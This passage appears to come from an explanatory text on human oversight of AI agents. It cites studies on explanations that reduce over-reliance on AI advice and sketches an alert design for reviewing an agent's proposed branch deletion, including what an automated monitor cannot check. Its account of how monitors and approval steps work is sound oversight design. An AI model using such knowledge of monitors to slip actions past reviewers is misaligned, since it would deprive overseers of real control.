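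*AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) cites studies in which some designs did better. Buçinca and colleagues found that people relied less on wrong advice when they had to engage with the explanation before deciding. Vasconcelos and colleagues found that explanations helped when they revealed where the AI might fail. In a medical study by Tschandl and colleagues, AI support with confidence scores improved diagnosis more than support without them.

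For the branch deletion, an alert along these lines might prompt the user to name the branches to delete before showing the agent's list, then highlight any that the user didn't name. It could also list what the monitor couldn't check, such as whether a colleague still needs one of the branches. This would take longer than clicking "approve", so a user could do it for five alerts in 1,000 commands, but not for every command.
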